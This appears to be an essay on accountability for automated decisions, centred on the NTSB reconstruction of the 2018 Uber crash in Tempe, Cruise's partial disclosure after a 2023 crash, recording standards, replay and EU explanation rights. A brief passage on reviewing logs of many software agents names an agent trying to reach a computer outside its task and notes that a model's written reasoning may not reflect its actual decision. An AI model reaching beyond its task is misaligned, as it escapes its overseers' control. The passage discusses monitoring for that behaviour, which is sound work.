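When nobody can step in before a machine acts, people can still examine the decision afterwards and hold someone to account for it. The reasons for the decision don't have to be readable when the machine acts. Investigators of the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, recovered most of the reasons later. This is a problem for premises 4 and 5 of the argument that the demands conflict, which imply that accountability will fail for stored responses because it needs the reasons for a decision and a stored response gives no usable ones.

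### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates transport accidents, worked out what had happened from the car's own data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

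| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path or action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths above |
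| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; hard braking suppressed for 1 s |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | – | Human operator takes the wheel |

Three design choices explain most of this. Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it ignored where the object had been before, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. The software was also not designed to expect that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. And if an emergency called for very hard braking, it waited one second to check that the danger was real or let the operator take over, then braked hard only if this could still prevent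 the collision.

Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The NTSB accepted that a delay might be reasonable on technical grounds, but criticised Uber for combining it with a rule against braking when braking could only soften an impact.

We can also use the recorded speeds to estimate how much each choice mattered. With 1.2 s left, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg and moving at 19.3 m/s, so to stop in time it had to brake at 19.3²/(2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s². Police found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Immediate full braking might just have saved her, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². The car could not avoid the collision within that limit, so the software's rules prohibited hard braking altogether. Removing only the delay would have sounded the alert a second earlier and changed little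 else.

If the software had also braked to soften the impact, the car would have hit her at roughly 30 mph instead of 39 mph. It could not have slowed much more because Uber also limited how abruptly braking could build up. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the car would have hit her at just over 20 mph.

Volvo's emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software drove, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

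No one wrote down a reason for the car's behaviour during those 5.6 seconds. Yet 20 months later the NTSB could say which rule had suppressed the braking and why Uber had adopted it. Premise 5 is therefore false for at least some stored responses. It holds for part of this one, because the timeline doesn't explain why the perception software classified Herzberg as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. The investigators could fault the design without knowing that, because developers should expect misclassifications in a system under development, and Uber could have designed the rest of the software to handle them. After the crash it did so by keeping an object's history when the classification changed.

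The data also helped to check what people said. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had logged no activity. However, recordings can also mislead. In the dashcam video, Herzberg appears only about 2 s before the impact, but investigators who visited the road at night could see much further. Polk (2019), a prosecutor who reviewed the case, concluded that the video probably did not show events accurately and asked for an expert to work out what the operator could have seen.

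### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, along with the operator's distraction, among the factors that led to the crash. But the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages over an accident. In Bovens's terms, the NTSB could make Uber explain itself, but any consequences had to come from other forums.

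Sheila Polk, the county attorney who wrote the 2019 letter, took the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but didn't explain why in the letter. By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019), and Arizona's governor had stopped Uber's tests in the state.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

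*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. That is a good question about supervision in general, but Vasquez did not have to be instant. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s in which to react. Vasquez had spent about a third of the time that the car was moving looking down, and her phone was streaming a video. (Her lawyers said that it was lying on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another phone.)

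Even so, Uber had known that this could happen. In the 11 months to February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It filmed every operator but seldom checked the footage unless someone reported a problem. In autumn 2017, it had also cut the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Vasquez only partly fits this description, since she could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But investigators traced much of the danger to Uber's decisions, and she was the only one a criminal court punished.

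### A disclosure that left out the worst part

In Tempe, the company gave investigators its data, but a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how accountability can fail when a company has good data and doesn't disclose it properly. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and pulled the car forward. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a minor scrape, but not when a person is under the car. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and updated the software to keep them stationary in similar cases, according to Krisher (2023).

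The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told officials, and Cruise filed the firm's findings with a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the day after the accident. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and let the "video speak for itself". Nobody at the first meetings with regulators mentioned the dragging aloud, and in three meetings that day a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Cruise did stress that the other driver had caused the accident. The video it showed to journalists stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

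Cruise did send the full video to NHTSA within hours of their meeting, and it discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. But Quinn Emanuel concluded that the company had misunderstood "what regulatory authorities need to know and when they need to know it" (Fortune, 2024). California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the crash. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deal to defer prosecution (Claims Journal, 2024).

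The inquiry had limits. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about General Motors' own. The firm did not interview the regulators. Cruise had kept better records of its car's movements than of its dealings with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and the firm could not establish for certain which video Cruise had shown the department, even after reviewing more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 people.

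A company that shows a regulator raw video technically meets its duty, but the regulator may not know what to look for, while the company does. Regulators could require the company to provide the original files with a written statement of the most serious facts, and make it an offence to omit any of those facts.

### What a useful record contains

In 2017 Alan Winfield, whose rescue robot had dithered between two victims, and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor readings and relevant facts about the robot's internal state. For the car that detects a half-hidden pedestrian, a useful record might look like this:

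| Item | Example | What a reviewer could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Decision 0.3 s after the first sensor signal | Whether the car met the deadline |
| Inputs | Camera and radar data; motorcycle 8 m behind | What the software had to go on |
| Uncertainty | Probability of a person 0.8 | Whether it should have been more cautious |
| Options considered | Brake at 3, 4 or 7 m/s² | Whether it missed a better one |
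| Rule or model version | Braking rules, version 12 | Who approved the rules, and after which tests |
| Action | Braking ordered and braking achieved | Whether the brakes did what the software ordered |

The software version number, which is easy to overlook, links what the car did in half a second to the months of company decisions behind it. Without it, nobody can be sure which engineers to question or which test results and approvals to examine.

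Everything except the inputs fits into a few hundred characters, but raw sensor data takes up much more space. A car that produced 1 gigabyte a second would fill 3.6 terabytes in an hour, so an ordinary car would probably keep only the last minute or so unless something triggered it to save more. Designers have to choose what triggers this. If the car saves data only after a collision or hard braking, it will lose most cases in which the software failed to notice someone and the car missed them by luck. For example, if the pedestrian with the cardboard box jumps back onto the pavement in time, the software may register nothing unusual.

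The law requires much less than this. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep their lane automatically, mainly on motorways. Each car's recorder must log when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry needs a time and often a reason, and the software version must be identifiable. The recorder must hold 2,500 entries. These records would show whether the driver or the car was in control, but they would not have preserved the changing classifications in Tempe. Investigators had those because Uber was testing the software and recorded far more than the regulation now requires.

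IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from an international association of engineers, is voluntary and broader. Because different people need different things, it sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At one level, for instance, a user can ask a robot why it just did something, and at the next the user can also ask what it would do in another situation. A carmaker could score well for investigators and badly for the public, so simply calling its car "transparent" would mean little.

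Logs can also grow too large for anyone to read. If a company runs 500 software agents over a 48-hour weekend and each writes 100 log entries an hour, they will produce 2.4 million entries. Someone who reads one every 5 seconds for eight hours a day would need 417 working days to finish, by which time it would be far too late to undo any harm. The company could have another AI model search the logs, but then reviewers would depend on that model to notice what matters. A better approach would be to decide beforehand which actions are serious enough to need their own short record, such as an agent's first attempt to reach a computer outside its task.

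### Replaying a decision and explaining it

With the right records, engineers can replay a decision by feeding the stored inputs into the same version of the software and checking that it produces the same action. A successful replay confirms that the log is genuine and the inputs complete, but it may explain very little. If investigators replay the case of the pedestrian with the cardboard box, the network again gives a 0.3 probability that she is a person, and they still don't know why it gives that number.

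To explain the figure, they have to change the image and run the network again. If they erase the box and the probability rises to 0.8, the box caused the network's error. They can then try other boxes, prams and umbrellas to find out how common the fault is. The answer is only approximate, since no one can test every object a person might carry, but it is enough to show the carmaker what to fix.

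Replay can also fail. If several programs run at once, a camera image that arrives a few milliseconds later may lead to a different result. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a company may have withdrawn the version that made the decision. Companies therefore have to keep old versions and any random numbers that the software used. A language model's written reasoning can't replace replay, because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

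People can sometimes explain a decision they can't replay. If the car's sensor data is lost, the carmaker can still defend the rule it installed, though nobody can tell whether the car applied it correctly.

### Whether anyone is responsible

Records help a forum only if there is somebody for it to hold responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn create a *responsibility gap*:

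1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can fully foresee or control a machine that learns how to behave.
3. The machine can't be responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of what such machines do.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He added that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

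The usual reply is that premise 1 is too strict. Somebody who lets a badly trained dog loose near a school can't foresee which child it will bite, but is still responsible, because they could foresee that kind of harm and could have prevented it. Uber was in much the same position. Nobody there could have predicted that Herzberg would cross that road on that evening, but the company did foresee that people would cross away from crosswalks. It trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely. Yet its software had not been designed to expect such crossings. In such cases people are responsible for the design, for the decision to put the machine on the road, and for the limits they set or failed to set.

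This reply does not cover every harm. A company may test its software thoroughly and still cause an accident that no one could reasonably have foreseen. Perhaps nobody is to blame in such a case, but the same is true of many accidents that involve no computer, and the law can still determine who pays.

I think the more serious difficulty is that too many people are each slightly responsible. At Uber, one decision reduced false alarms, another stopped two radars from interfering with each other, and a third simplified the crew's work. Each had a reason, and different people may have made them. The danger came largely from the combination. Nobody had the specific job of assessing it, because Uber's testing division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

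Lawmakers can fill this sort of gap by naming in advance who must answer for a machine's decisions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which takes effect in stages, requires an authorised company to answer for how a self-driving car drives, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is in control. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, which covers software in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, an injured person need not prove that anyone was careless. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. This gives carmakers a financial reason to keep good records.

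### Rights to an explanation in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Companies that supply or use such a system must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties, like those on human oversight, start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

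Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system from the listed fields to make a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article has applied since August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so it probably has no practical effect before December 2027. It also excludes critical infrastructure, so residents who lose their homes because the flood system opened a sluice could not use it to demand an explanation, even though the system would have to keep logs.

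EU data protection law already gives people a stronger right in some cases. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. She asked how the agency had reached this result. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The agency could not just send her a complicated formula or a list of every computing step, but it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the agency claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

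The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. The Court's example of changed data resembles the cardboard box test, which a company can run even on an opaque model. The ruling covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which might include a bank blocking a payment to a sick relative. The customer could then have a right to an explanation, even though fraud detection falls outside the AI Act's list. The bank would have weeks to prepare the explanation, so this right need not slow the decision.

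### What people are owed besides an explanation

People can clearly explain a decision that they made in a bad way. Grant and colleagues imagine a judge who tosses a coin to decide whether a defendant gets bail, and tells him so. She is perfectly transparent but still wrongs him. Grant and colleagues hold that people who make important decisions owe those affected *due consideration*, which means deciding in a way that responds properly to each person's moral claims.

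Decision-makers must consider the relevant evidence. Suppose a risk score labels a defendant dangerous because of his criminal record, but his neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his behaviour and that surgeons have removed it. The score may be accurate on average, but it can't take account of the testimony, and a judge who relied on it alone would treat him unfairly. Decision-makers must also set some evidence aside, such as an applicant's race. If a system is opaque, they may be unable to tell whether it has ignored something relevant or used something forbidden.

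Grant and colleagues also argue that some decisions need a person to make them, however good the machine is. They imagine software that predicts with perfect accuracy how each juror would vote, by following the same reasoning as that juror. The court sends the jurors home and uses the software. Every verdict is the same as the jury's would have been, and the defendant could even receive a full account of how the software reached it. They think something is still wrong, because no fellow citizen has considered the defendant's case and taken responsibility for punishing him.

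Some readers will not share this reaction, particularly if the software would also spare innocent people from tired or prejudiced jurors. Grant and colleagues accept that these advantages could outweigh the duty. They also say that adding a person is not enough, since someone who approves a machine's recommendation without thinking gives the defendant no more consideration than the machine does.

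The same idea leads Grant and colleagues to a different account of what is wrong with autonomous weapons. Critics of Sparrow point out that wars have always included accidental deaths for which nobody is directly responsible. Grant and colleagues answer that a malfunctioning bomb differs from a weapon that selects the wrong target, because in the second case someone has handed over the decision to kill. On this view, delegating that decision is the main wrong, and it would remain wrong even if a general accepted full responsibility for every death.

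It is less clear what due consideration requires of a braking car. Grant and colleagues say that people should normally consider the matter "as carefully as circumstances allow" before deciding to take a life, and with 0.79 s left, circumstances allow almost no consideration. A human driver would have no time for it either, so the pedestrian doesn't lose much if software brakes instead. The designers do have time, but they can consider her only as a member of a group, such as people who step out from between parked vans or cross in the middle of the block. Uber's software made no provision for people like Herzberg unless it recognised them as pedestrians and kept doing so. If Grant and colleagues are right, the company owed such people consideration before it put the car on the road, and the NTSB's reconstruction could not provide it afterwards.
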